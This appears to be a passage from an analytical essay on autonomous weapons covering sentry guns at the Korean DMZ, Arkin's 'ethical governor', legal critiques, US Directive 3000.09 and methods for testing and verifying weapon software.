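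Wood replies that the law requires the person surrendering to make it clear, by laying down arms and raising his hands, showing a white flag or saying so, and attackers do not have to guess his intentions. Wood believes that machines can reliably recognise such signals, but he has little evidence from Korea. Velez-Green reports that the SGR-A1 can recognise a person who drops his weapon and raises his hands, and Human Rights Watch (2012) published a 2007 photograph of the gun being tested with a "surrendering" soldier. Neither source gives an error rate, and a surrender is easiest to recognise when a cooperative actor performs it in front of a camera.

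Real cases would be harder to judge. A man with a broken arm raises only one hand, and a white cloth at air temperature may hardly show on a heat camera. A soldier climbing a fence has both arms up but is not surrendering. The gun also has to keep recognising the gesture. If it checks once a second and misses raised hands in 2 per cent of independent checks, the chance of at least one miss in a minute is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70 per cent. If one miss is enough to trigger fire, a man standing still with his hands up will probably die before a patrol reaches him.

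Designers can fix this by having the gun hold fire on a person from the first time it recognises his surrender. But an attacker who knows the rule can raise his hands, wait for the gun to stand down, and walk up to it with a grenade. Feigning surrender to attack is perfidy, a violation of the laws of war, and Wood notes that a person who keeps fighting while he waves a white flag is not automatically protected. Designers could therefore make the gun hold fire only if a person drops his weapon, raises his hands and stays where he is, and cancel the hold only if he picks up the weapon or advances. These conditions make the trick harder, but they endanger a frightened man who surrenders honestly and then runs towards safety.

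An agreed signal would reduce the ambiguity. South Korea could announce by loudspeaker and leaflet that its guns will not fire on anyone who walks along a lit path or stands at a marked post with empty hands. A camera can detect a person's position more easily than a gesture. The signal would help defectors who had heard of it, but North Korean guards would also hear of it and could watch the path. It would not help a lost civilian who had not heard of it or a wounded man who could not reach the post.

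The other remedy is to deploy the guns more narrowly, which Velez-Green and Wood both recommend in some form. Keeping civilians out of the zone reduces the danger to them, but not the danger to soldiers who have stopped fighting and are trying to surrender.

### Warning, delay and approval

A sentry gun can warn people before it uses lethal force. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* says that the SGR-A1 could fire rubber bullets as a warning, and StrategyPage reports that the Super aEgis II has a loudspeaker audible 3 kilometres away. Sound takes almost nine seconds to travel that far, so the software has to allow for the delay before it treats a person as having ignored an order.

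A person may also fail to obey because he is deaf or concussed, does not understand Korean, or is too frightened to move. A warning therefore lets some innocent people avoid being shot, but failure to obey it does not prove that a person is hostile, as the unanswered calls to Iran Air 655 showed. Rubber bullets may warn people who cannot hear, but they are accurate only at short range, and a person hit by one may reasonably run.

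Waiting is often the best response, because nobody sits at the gun. Suppose an intruder is 800 metres from the gun, walking towards it at one metre per second, and a guard post stands 200 metres behind the gun. If his rifle is accurate to 400 metres, he cannot threaten the post until he is 200 metres from the gun, which takes him ten minutes. In that time the gun can repeat its warnings, light up the ground and call a patrol. A nervous sentry in the gun's place might feel he had to shoot much sooner.

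Ten minutes is also long enough for an operator to decide whether to fire on a single intruder. But if each decision takes 30 seconds, forty intruders arriving together would take him 20 minutes, and the last of them would reach the post before he had judged them. Velez-Green argues for guns that fire without permission because waves of attackers could overwhelm the operators. He also argues that a defence that does not have to wait for operators would deter North Korea from attacking. His argument is strongest for a mass attack, so commanders could keep most of the benefit by requiring approval until one begins. In a surprise attack, however, they might lift that requirement too late.

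He offers an off-switch, at the gun or at a remote post, as protection against mistakes in automatic mode, but concedes that it might not save the first people shot. According to StrategyPage, the Super aEgis II hits a single person with a first burst of four or five rounds. The off-switch therefore does not protect someone who enters the zone alone.

If an intruder is already aiming at a patrol, a gun programmed to protect other people has to fire within a second or two, before an operator could follow what was happening. It also has to recognise a weapon and the direction in which it points. Wood discusses an imaginary drone that mistakes mops and brooms for rifles. At night, a sentry gun could make the same mistake with a hoe on the shoulder of a farmer from Daeseong-dong, and if he turned towards a patrol to ask for help, nothing in the gun's rule would stop it from firing.

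## The ethical governor: programming the laws of war as limits on fire

A sentry gun will spare a surrendering soldier or a farmer with a hoe only if somebody has written a condition for that case. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed translating the laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement into logical statements that software would check before every shot. He named this software the ethical governor, after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits.

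The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons, and permits, modifies or blocks each attack the software proposes. In the laboratory's demonstrations, the software proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so all the restraint came from the governor. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, though it was unclear whether the Department of Defense would ever use the system.

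### How the algorithm works

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the algorithm, which runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and a person has accepted responsibility. The software first turns sensor readings, mission orders and outside intelligence into assertions, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It also calculates a level of certainty for the target's identity. If that level is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not attack, but it can move to get a better view.

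The software then checks its constraints. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement. A proposed attack passes if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Finally, the software searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target without excessive harm to civilians.

Write c for the certainty, τ for the threshold, F₁ to Fₘ for the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ for the obligations. The governor permits fire when

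c ≥ τ, none of F₁, …, Fₘ is true, at least one of O₁, …, Oₙ is true, and an attack with acceptable civilian harm exists.

The governor's rule has the same form as the rule for the invented air defence battery at the start. Identification and the obligations define the region E, and the prohibitions are hold-fire conditions. The main difference is that the battery compared speeds and altitudes with fixed limits, whereas the governor's conditions depend on legal questions, such as whether a building is a hospital or a man has surrendered.

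The governor is stricter than the law because it blocks any attack that no obligation requires, whereas a soldier may lawfully attack an enemy soldier without being ordered to. When the governor blocks an attack, it tells the operator and the robot's planning software which constraint was responsible.

### A convoy near a hospital

In one of the laboratory's published scenarios, a simulated drone finds an enemy convoy inside a designated kill zone. A hospital stands a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south.

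| Step | Facts and rules in the scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The drone has identified an enemy convoy | Continue |
| Prohibitions | The convoy is inside the kill zone and no prohibition applies to it | Continue |
| Obligations | "Enemy convoys must be engaged" | Continue |
| Release positions that would damage the hospital | The laws of war protect hospitals | Reject |
| Release positions that would damage the apartment building | Too much civilian harm for a target of this importance | Reject |
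| A position that spares both buildings | People in the taxi may die | Accept |

The prototype judged civilian harm using a table with five levels of military importance. It tolerated no civilian harm at the lowest level and high civilian harm at the highest. The convoy's importance allowed only low harm, and the possible deaths in the taxi fell within that limit.

The drone dropped a guided bomb. It also carried four Hellfire missiles. The designers had given the bomb a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and each missile a 20 per cent chance. The bomb endangered civilians within 2,000 feet of the impact, while a missile endangered only those within 20 feet. But the search starts with the most effective weapon, finds its least harmful release position, and tries a weaker weapon only if the harm is still unacceptable. It therefore stopped at the bomb without checking whether the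 missiles could spare the taxi. If the missiles' chances were independent, firing all four would have destroyed the convoy with a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent.

Some commanders would accept those lower odds to protect the people in the taxi. Arkin and colleagues base this step on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths, not just avoid intending them. The procedure minimises harm for one weapon at a time, which is a weaker aim. The software applied its rules correctly, so a commander would discover only by reading the search procedure that it never compared the missiles with the bomb.

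In another scenario, loosely based on a real event, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone. The designers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, and one rule prohibited attacking targets near such landmarks, so the governor blocked the attack and informed the commander.

### What the simulations tested

Arkin's final report to the army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes working prototypes in MissionLab, his laboratory's simulator. The demonstrations showed that software can apply a set of legal constraints to a situation described to it and block an attack that violates one of them.

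The designers gave the software much of the information a robot would have to discover in a war. They marked the hospital, the cemetery and the kill zones on a map, chose the importance of each target, and invented the weapons' effects. They also assumed that the robot could identify targets accurately and estimate its own uncertainty. Arkin and colleagues say current technology cannot do this in most situations. The scenarios are individual demonstrations and do not measure how often robots would make errors in the field.

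The people who wrote the rules also wrote the scenarios, so they could not include a situation they had not thought of. An outside tester could begin by deleting the cemetery from the map. Without that information, the prohibition would not apply, and the governor would probably approve the attack on the funeral if an obligation covered the soldiers.

### Withdrawing weapons after unexpected harm

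The laboratory also built a component meant to limit repeated mistakes. After an attack, the robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted. Unexpected harm or criticism from an operator raises a number called guilt, which involves no feeling. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it can only do work such as reconnaissance until people review the mission or an operator overrides the restriction and accepts responsibility.

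The amount of guilt an attack adds is

a × (β − θ),

where β is a weighted total of the harm, θ is the robot's starting threshold, and a is a scaling factor that falls as the mission becomes more important. In one scenario, the robot's first bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building, with a set to 0.75. Suppose each death counts for 30 and the building for 20, and θ is zero. The attack then adds 0.75 × 80 = 60. If the robot loses its bombs at 30 and its missiles at 50, it has only its gun left. On a more important mission with a at 0.25, the same attack adds 20 and the robot keeps everything.

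This mechanism limits the damage a faulty robot can do after its first error. But it works only if the robot learns of the error. In the scenario, troops on the ground discovered the two deaths. A robot operating alone might never find out, especially if it had classified the dead civilians as soldiers. Ten robots with the same fault could also each make a first error, unless the first robot's discovery changed the settings of the others.

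### Refusing to fire by default

In an interview with the Italian Fondazione Bassetti, Arkin says he starts from a "null hypothesis" that the robot may never use its weapon. He then adds the legal prohibitions, followed by a few easily recognised situations in which the robot should fire. He can accept such a strict default because the robot need not defend itself, and its destruction "means nothing from my perspective".

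The default of not firing is valuable in a situation nobody foresaw, because no obligation to fire will cover it. Suppose a drone has orders to attack tanks and military convoys and meets a parade of tractors. If the software recognises tractors, or reports low certainty, the drone does nothing, even if its programmers never thought of parades. A weapon that fires at every large vehicle in an area unless an exception applies would need a rule exempting the tractors.

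The protection disappears if the software wrongly classifies the parade as a military convoy with high certainty. The obligation to attack convoys then applies and the case looks familiar, so the default is never used. Unusual objects can easily produce such errors. Even a 99 per cent threshold would not have caught the errors of image classifiers that mistook static-like patterns for animals and other objects. The default works only if the software's certainty falls when the situation is strange, and testers would have to check this with objects that the designers did not use.

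Missing evidence can also lead the governor to permit fire when it should hold it. The governor permits fire only if it finds an obligation to fire and no prohibition against it. Ordinary rule-based software often treats any statement it cannot establish as false. A governor that worked this way would assume that a clinic missing from its map does not exist. Designers could avoid this by adding "unknown" as a third possible answer and having the governor hold fire whenever it occurs.

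| What the software knows about hospitals near the target | Unknown treated as false | Unknown treated as a reason to hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| There is one | Holds | Holds |
| There is none | May fire | May fire |
| It has no reliable information | May fire | Holds |

The stricter version would probably block most attacks in a town, where a robot can seldom rule out people inside a building. That might be a good reason to keep the weapon out of towns. Holding fire can also endanger people. A drone hunting convoys can let one go, but if a ship holds fire on an approaching missile, its crew may die. Arkin's willingness to sacrifice the robot helps only when no people depend on it for protection.

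### Mission limits in formal logic

The governor stores each constraint with its legal origin, a plain description and a logical form. The logical form of a constraint against attacks near cultural landmarks, for example, is true when the software has identified a target and placed it near a landmark. Operators can change mission-specific rules, such as the boundaries of a kill zone, but altering constraints drawn from the laws of war requires two-key permission.

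Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that much of the work used first-order predicate logic, which can make statements about every member of a group, such as all hospitals in an area. He said the logic "doesn't have to be deep" because the material is often so explicit. He credited Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute with earlier work in deontic logic, which has symbols for what an agent must or may do. The prototype used simpler statements joined by "and", "or" and "not".

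Writing limits this way lets engineers prove things about them. Under the governor's rule, the weapon may fire only if every condition is met. If any prohibition applies, firing is therefore not allowed, whatever the other conditions are. This proof covers every combination of conditions, including millions that nobody could test one at a time, provided the program implements the rule correctly and the weapon cannot fire unless the rule is satisfied.

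The proof covers only what the software has recorded, so it does not protect a hospital that the software has failed to identify. It also does not cover changes after the check. Suppose a bomb endangers people within 600 metres and falls for 20 seconds. In that time, a bus moving at 10 metres per second travels 200 metres. To guarantee that no bus drives into danger, the software has to find the area clear out to 800 metres, an area 78 per cent larger than the danger zone itself. Temporal logic, which can express "always" and "until", lets designers state this requirement precisely. The guarantee still assumes that no vehicle goes faster than 10 metres per second and that the software has detected every vehicle.

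### Three difficulties in following the law

Schieman (2024), who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, doubts in *LAWS and the Law* that legal rules are as explicit as Arkin suggests. He identifies three obstacles to building a machine that follows the laws of war, which he calls the problems of heterogeneity, semantics and global reasoning.

Heterogeneity means that laws differ in how specific they are and in whether they forbid, require or only permit conduct. A computer instruction gives an exact action for an exact condition, while a moral principle such as "treat people with respect" covers countless cases without listing them. Laws range between these extremes. People grasp such differences intuitively, but a programmer has to represent them. The governor avoids part of the problem by sorting everything into prohibitions and obligations and ignoring mere permission to fire.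 A ban on attacking hospitals fits this scheme, but a duty to take precautions is harder to fit because it covers an open-ended series of actions before and during an attack.

The semantic problem is that legal words have no fixed numerical meaning. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces attacking at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Schieman points out that the force of this rule depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable". A strict reading forbids many attacks that a lenient one permits, and communities differ in what they consider reasonable.

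The prototype's table of civilian harm has the same weakness. It permits "low" harm for a target of modest importance. If the programmers define low as no more than one expected death, the governor blocks an attack on a convoy beside a taxi with three people in it, but if they set the limit at five, it allows the attack. Both versions implement the same table, and no logical check will show which limit is lawful, so whoever chooses the number is making a legal and moral judgement.

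Global reasoning means applying many rules together, while considering their purposes and past cases. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, which a reader could hardly infer from the word alone. Interpretations also change, so a program can become outdated even if no one amends the treaty.

Schieman gives a harder example from wars against insurgents. The law protects vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. Rules of engagement have sometimes let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that appeared to be collecting the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. If two men load a bleeding man and a rifle into an unmarked van, a governor that protects only marked ambulances might approve an attack, while one that protects any vehicle carrying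 wounded people would hold fire. To choose between these rules, a person has to weigh the purpose of protecting medical vehicles against the military reason for firing on unmarked ones.

When rules conflict, the governor lets any prohibition override every obligation. This is usually the safer order, but it can defeat a rule's purpose. For example, a prohibition on attacking anyone near a cultural landmark would protect soldiers while they blow up a museum. A programmer who foresaw this case could add an exception for it.

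Schieman does not consider these problems unsolvable, and he allows that solutions may come sooner than anyone expects. He also takes seriously the objection that a machine need only comply with the law, whether or not it understands or follows rules. If a machine trained on examples killed fewer civilians, everyone might be better off. He replies that nobody could be confident that such a machine had learned never to target civilians. It might have learned something that resembles that rule in familiar cases but fails in a new one.

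This reply works well against a system whose rules all come from training, but less well against Arkin's design, where the ban on attacking civilians is written out explicitly and anyone can inspect it. However, if the governor relies on a trained classifier to identify civilians, an engineer can inspect the ban and still not know whom the classifier will label a civilian.

### Can anyone write down moral judgement?

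The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a more fundamental objection in 2015. They argued that moral judgement cannot be codified, meaning that no list of rules, however long, would let someone without moral judgement reach the right answer in every case. Following the rules would sometimes be wrong, and recognising when would require moral judgement. If they are right, better programming cannot make the governor reach the right answer in every case.

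Arkin could answer that he is programming only the law, which is already written down, and not all of morality. This answer works for a boundary or a list of protected sites. But lawmakers use words such as "reasonable" because they cannot settle every case in advance, and they leave the rest to the judgement of whoever applies the law. The objection therefore still applies to those parts of the law.

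Programmed limits can still be useful. A ban on firing into a hospital can prevent many wrongful attacks even if no set of rules could identify every rightful one. The governor uses rules both to authorise fire and to block it. The objection is much stronger against authorising fire, because a person can still decide whether to fire after the governor blocks a shot.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that a machine cannot act for the right moral reasons, which would count against it even if it made no mistakes. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the machine decides nothing and only carries out targeting rules that people wrote, so when it kills, a person has decided to kill. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the attack involves no human judgement, but it makes the difficulty with unforeseen situations clearer. A programmer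 who decided last year that a robot may attack convoys made no judgement about a parade of tractors that nobody had imagined.

### Correct rules, wrong facts

Even if the governor applies the law perfectly, it can approve an unlawful attack when its facts are wrong. Before it can approve an attack, the software has to establish who the target is, whether he has surrendered, what the nearby buildings are, how many civilians are close enough to be killed, and where the robot is. Suppose each of these five answers has an independent 3 per cent chance of being wrong in a way that makes an unlawful attack look lawful. The chance of at least one such error is then 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent.

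Adding prohibitions helps only if the software can get the evidence needed to apply them. If the cameras identify a school as a barracks, a rule against attacking schools will not protect it, and a rule against attacking children will not protect the pupils if it relies on the same cameras. An independent source, such as a current list of schools from a local authority, would help more than either rule.

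*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists better recognition of combatants and civilians among the "daunting problems" that remain. Its author, Arkin, expects robots to eventually surpass people because they will have more kinds of sensors and combine information faster. Better sensors can reduce uncertainty about what is present, but they may not resolve what it means. A sharper picture of the van would show the wounded man and the rifle more clearly but leave the legal question open.

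### Better than soldiers

Arkin's main reply to his critics is that robots need only behave better than soldiers, not perfectly. A robot need not shoot out of fear for its own life, feels no anger, and need not distort evidence to fit an expectation, as the crew that shot down Iran Air 655 may have done. He also suggests that a robot watching the soldiers it works alongside could report their crimes, and that its presence alone might deter some crimes.

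He supports the comparison by citing a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's Office of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, which the survey defined as needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants.

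The survey is good evidence that soldiers' conduct could improve. But it measured attitudes and admitted mistreatment, not how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, and Arkin has no comparable figure for robots. Suppose soldiers kill eight civilians unlawfully or by mistake in 10,000 encounters, three in anger and five through misidentification. A robot without anger could kill seven through misidentification in the same number of encounters and still do better than the soldiers. Arkin's standard therefore allows a robot that is worse than soldiers at recognising civilians, as long as it prevents enough deliberate killing.

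For this reason the reply is strongest on atrocities, since a programmed ban could stop a massacre that soldiers might commit in revenge. It is weakest on brittleness, because such a ban would do little to prevent an attack on a misidentified parade. Average performance can also hide a fault that all the robots share. A thousand robots may do better than soldiers for a year and then all make the same mistake when the enemy changes vehicles. The comparison needs trials in which soldiers and robots judge the same cases, both typical and unusual.

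People also disagree about whether Arkin's standard of matching or slightly beating soldiers is high enough, including people who view technology positively. In an online survey that Arkin conducted for the army project, 66 per cent of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59 per cent thought that a robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. Policymakers and respondents with military experience were more likely than others to favour equal standards. The typical respondent was an educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive view of technology, so the percentages do not represent any country's public.

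### The soldier in the comparison

Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers have biases, physical limits and strong emotions, and combat makes all of these worse. He concludes that improvements in sensors and artificial intelligence will eventually enable machines to comply with the laws of war better than people do.

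A critic cannot refute Arkin by pointing to what an ideal soldier would do. This answers part of Schieman's case, since a soldier may also misread the word "reasonable" or overlook a relevant rule. Schieman says the difficulty of legal rules may partly explain why soldiers so often break them. But he adds that soldiers usually understand what the law requires even when they disobey it, and that machines have not generally achieved that understanding.

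Human weakness does not show that a machine is reliable, so Heller's forecast depends on technical progress that no one has yet demonstrated. Soldiers tend to get worse when they are tired, frightened or angry, while software tends to get worse when a case differs from those its designers prepared for. A machine might therefore judge better than an exhausted soldier in a routine engagement, but worse than a rested soldier in an unfamiliar one. Neither result would settle which should control the weapon in a place where soldiers are often exhausted and unfamiliar cases are common.

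### Fewer rules in narrow settings

A more modest reply is that a weapon used only in a simple setting needs far fewer rules. A system that intercepts missiles over open sea does not have to recognise surrender, wounded soldiers or funerals. Its designers can use measurable limits on speed, direction and position in place of disputed legal terms. This largely avoids all three of Schieman's difficulties, but it leaves the system without a general ability to follow the laws of war.

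Giving a weapon a narrow task does not remove the objection about perception. Patriot and Phalanx both had narrow tasks, yet Patriot shot down a Tornado and Phalanx fired at chaff. A setting can also be less simple than its planners suppose. Korea's Demilitarized Zone, for example, has a civilian village inside it. Someone has to confirm that the setting is still empty enough for the rules to work, and be able to switch the weapon off when it is not.

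Where a few measurable rules are enough, an ethical governor adds little to an ordinary engagement rule with a geographic boundary and a time limit. It would add most in a crowded town, where legal judgements matter at every step, but its rules are hardest to write there and its evidence is least reliable.

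## Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks: official requirements for testing and limits

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023, sets requirements for testing autonomous weapons and limiting their attacks. It covers rule-based weapons and those that use machine learning, but not mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

### What the directive requires

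The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires the US Department of Defense to design its weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. An officer who decides when to switch a Phalanx to automatic could be exercising enough judgment to comply.

Directive 3000.09 requires testers to try each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. If a weapon like the Harpy had no radio link, it could only break off. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a ten-hour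 search over a whole province can still comply.

The controls must show trained operators which actions they have to take, which the system will take by itself, and what state the system is in. A display that met this requirement would have warned the Patriot officer who ordered the launchers made ready in 2003.

When engineers change a weapon after its first operational tests, testers must check that its safety features still work. They look for new operating states and for changes in how the system moves between states. In 2003, Patriot had four such states, which combined two engagement modes with two launcher settings. The dangerous transition was from automatic mode with launchers on standby to automatic mode with launchers ready. If a software update created a new transition like that, the Pentagon's test office could order a retest of the whole system. The armed services must also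 watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for more testing.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve some weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Among other things, the officials check whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

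The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 exempts many weapons. The table shows how it would apply to the kinds of weapon in the earlier cases if each were a new American system.

| Weapon | Category in the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending an air base from missiles | Supervised local defence against objects | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against objects | No |
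| HARM fired at a radar the pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Harpy | Autonomous, because its operators choose only a type of radar | Yes |
| Sentry gun with an automatic mode | Autonomous, with people as targets | Yes |
| Mine | Outside the directive | No |

Under the directive, whether a weapon needs the review depends on the modes it has, so a sentry gun with an autonomous mode would need it even if every customer used only the semi-autonomous mode. DoDAAM's assurance about its customers would therefore not exempt the Super aEgis II.

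Patriot and Phalanx have both hit friendly forces, yet both fall into categories exempt from senior review, though they still have to meet the requirements for testing and controls. A reason for the exemption is that an enemy missile may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. That reason is stronger for a gun on a ship in open water than for a missile battery beneath busy air routes. Patriot's broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles raised the same question about non-targets that the reviewers ask.

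The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), congressional researchers knew of no weapon that had gone through it by 2019. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had since, a defence official declined to comment on individual weapons.

### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

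Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, describes the new version as the first major update since 2012 (Scharre 2023). According to the US Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone 2023), the core is unchanged. Human Rights Watch agrees that the department did not radically change the policy, but considers it an inadequate response to the risks. A comparison with the 2012 text (US Department of Defense 2012) supports the view that the core is the same, although several changes matter for rule-based weapons.

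| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing achieves | It will "ensure" that weapons work as intended | It will provide "sufficient confidence" |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start choosing its own targets | No separate rule |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
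| Changed surroundings | No specific duty to monitor them | A duty to monitor them and test again if necessary |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

The area limit is an improvement, because a weapon can stray into a town well before its time limit expires. Dropping the rule on lost communications may matter less than it seems, because a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and would normally need senior approval under the new text. The wider waiver does not remove the duty to review a weapon's legality, which the 2023 directive also imposes in another section.

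### Did the department replace the directive in 2026?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September, within 90 days, and ordered a review every year in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wanted the update to reflect the rapid development of AI and ensure that the systems respect the chain of command. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) thought the revision could radically change the American approach.

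As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have published a new version of the directive, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. The department may have revised it without an announcement, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new doctrine warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That can be true only if "AI" excludes rule-based defences, since Phalanx already selects and strikes targets by itself in automatic mode.

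Written requirements also depend on people to carry them out. In October 2026 GAO reported on how ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects compared with a 2021 memo on responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the memo's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. The Pentagon office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and GAO was not auditing compliance with Directive 3000.09. But the directive also relies on monitoring after deployment, so a shortage of people to organise it would weaken both policies.

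### What a run of successful tests can prove

The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" was justified, because no series of trials can show that a weapon will never fail. Suppose a weapon has an unknown probability p of an unintended engagement in each trial, and n independent trials produce none. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

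(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. Lowering it to one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure. These would take 342 years at one live trial an hour, day and night, or 35 days in a simulator that ran one trial a second. If one trial failed, testers would need about 4.7 million trials in total to reach the same bound.

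The trials also have to be independent. When software always gives the same answer to the same input, testers learn nothing new by repeating a case, so replaying one recorded attack a million times is in effect one trial.

Even a valid bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of three million trials without a failure involve friendly aircraft with broken transponders. Those 30,000 trials give a bound of one failure in 10,000 for such aircraft. If battle damage raises their share of the traffic to 20 per cent, they alone could produce an overall failure rate as high as one in 50,000, which is 20 times the bound the testers reported.

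Testers can also leave out a well-known condition. The F-22s' computers failed at the international date line, and the air force had good reason to expect that fighters sent across the Pacific would cross it.

Public accounts do not include the faulty code, but a simple example shows how crossing the 180-degree line of longitude can cause an error. Software often stores eastern longitudes as positive numbers and western ones as negative. An aircraft that flies from 179.9 degrees east to 179.9 degrees west has moved 0.2 degrees, but a program that subtracts one stored number from the other gets 359.8 degrees, almost a full circle. Three million flights over Nevada would never reveal this error, but one flight across the line could, whether real or in a simulator running the same software.

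In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must also use another service's test results to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. These rules make it an immediate concern whether the weapons were tested in surroundings like those where they will be used.

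This saves time when drones are already attacking, and Hegseth wants commanders to count delay as a risk too. But a gun cleared at a desert outpost may be used against the same drones beside a civilian airport, where the other traffic is different. The memo allows a new review in that case if someone recognises the move as a material change.

### Finding failures that trials miss

Before running any trials, engineers can look for dangerous conditions with a hazard analysis, which starts with a harm and works backwards to the events that could cause it. The invented air defence battery shoots down a friendly jet if the jet flies low and straight at the base, its transponder fails, and the crew does not stop the shot. If these events happen independently in 1 flight in 50, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2, the battery shoots down an average of one friendly jet in 100,000 flights.

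But the same battle damage that breaks a transponder may also force the pilot to fly home low and straight. If such damage occurs in 1 flight in 2,000 and the crew stops half the shots, the rate is 1 in 4,000, or 25 times higher. The analysis is useful because it prompts engineers to look for such connections, but it leaves out any they don't think of.

A simulator can then test the battery's software against thousands of damaged jets. When changed software is retested, the directive calls for using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. Simulated trials are inexpensive, but they include only the conditions that programmers have modelled. If the programmers leave out interference between neighbouring radars, the simulation will not produce the kind of false missile track that may have led to the loss of the F/A-18 in Iraq.

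Formal verification extends the kind of proof possible for Arkin's governor to a model of the whole weapon. As a small example, Patriot had four states in 2003, and in each one a track either met the engagement rule or did not, which gives eight combinations. An engineer could use a program called a model checker to find out whether any sequence of orders launches a missile without an operator approving that target. The program would find that a single order, to bring the launchers to ready, is enough when the battery is in automatic mode and a track meets the rule.

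The engineer still has to think of the question to check. Patriot's designers intended automatic mode to launch without specific approval, so they might have seen no reason to check for it. A proof about these eight combinations also would not show whether the track was a real missile.

Some faults will remain after all these checks, so designers can add a run-time monitor, a separate and usually small program that checks the weapon's behaviour during operation and forces it into a safe state when it breaks a limit. On a battery that can fire every four seconds, a monitor could lock the launchers after two shots until the crew confirms that the attack is real. A false alarm would then cause at most two wrong shots, even if the crew needed 20 seconds to assess the situation. In a real mass attack, the same 20-second delay would prevent the battery from firing about five shots.

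The directive's limits on time and area suit a monitor that switches the weapon to a safe state, since a clock and a position are easier to check than a target's identity. The monitor must act before the weapon reaches the limit. A loitering munition flying at 185 kilometres an hour covers about 600 metres in 12 seconds. If it needs that long to detect the limit and turn, the monitor must trigger at least that far inside the boundary, plus a margin for navigation errors. The monitor also needs a position source separate from the weapon's satellite navigation, or false satellite signals will mislead both. When a ship is under missile attack, the monitor has no fully safe state to switch its weapons to.

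### Control before the moment of firing

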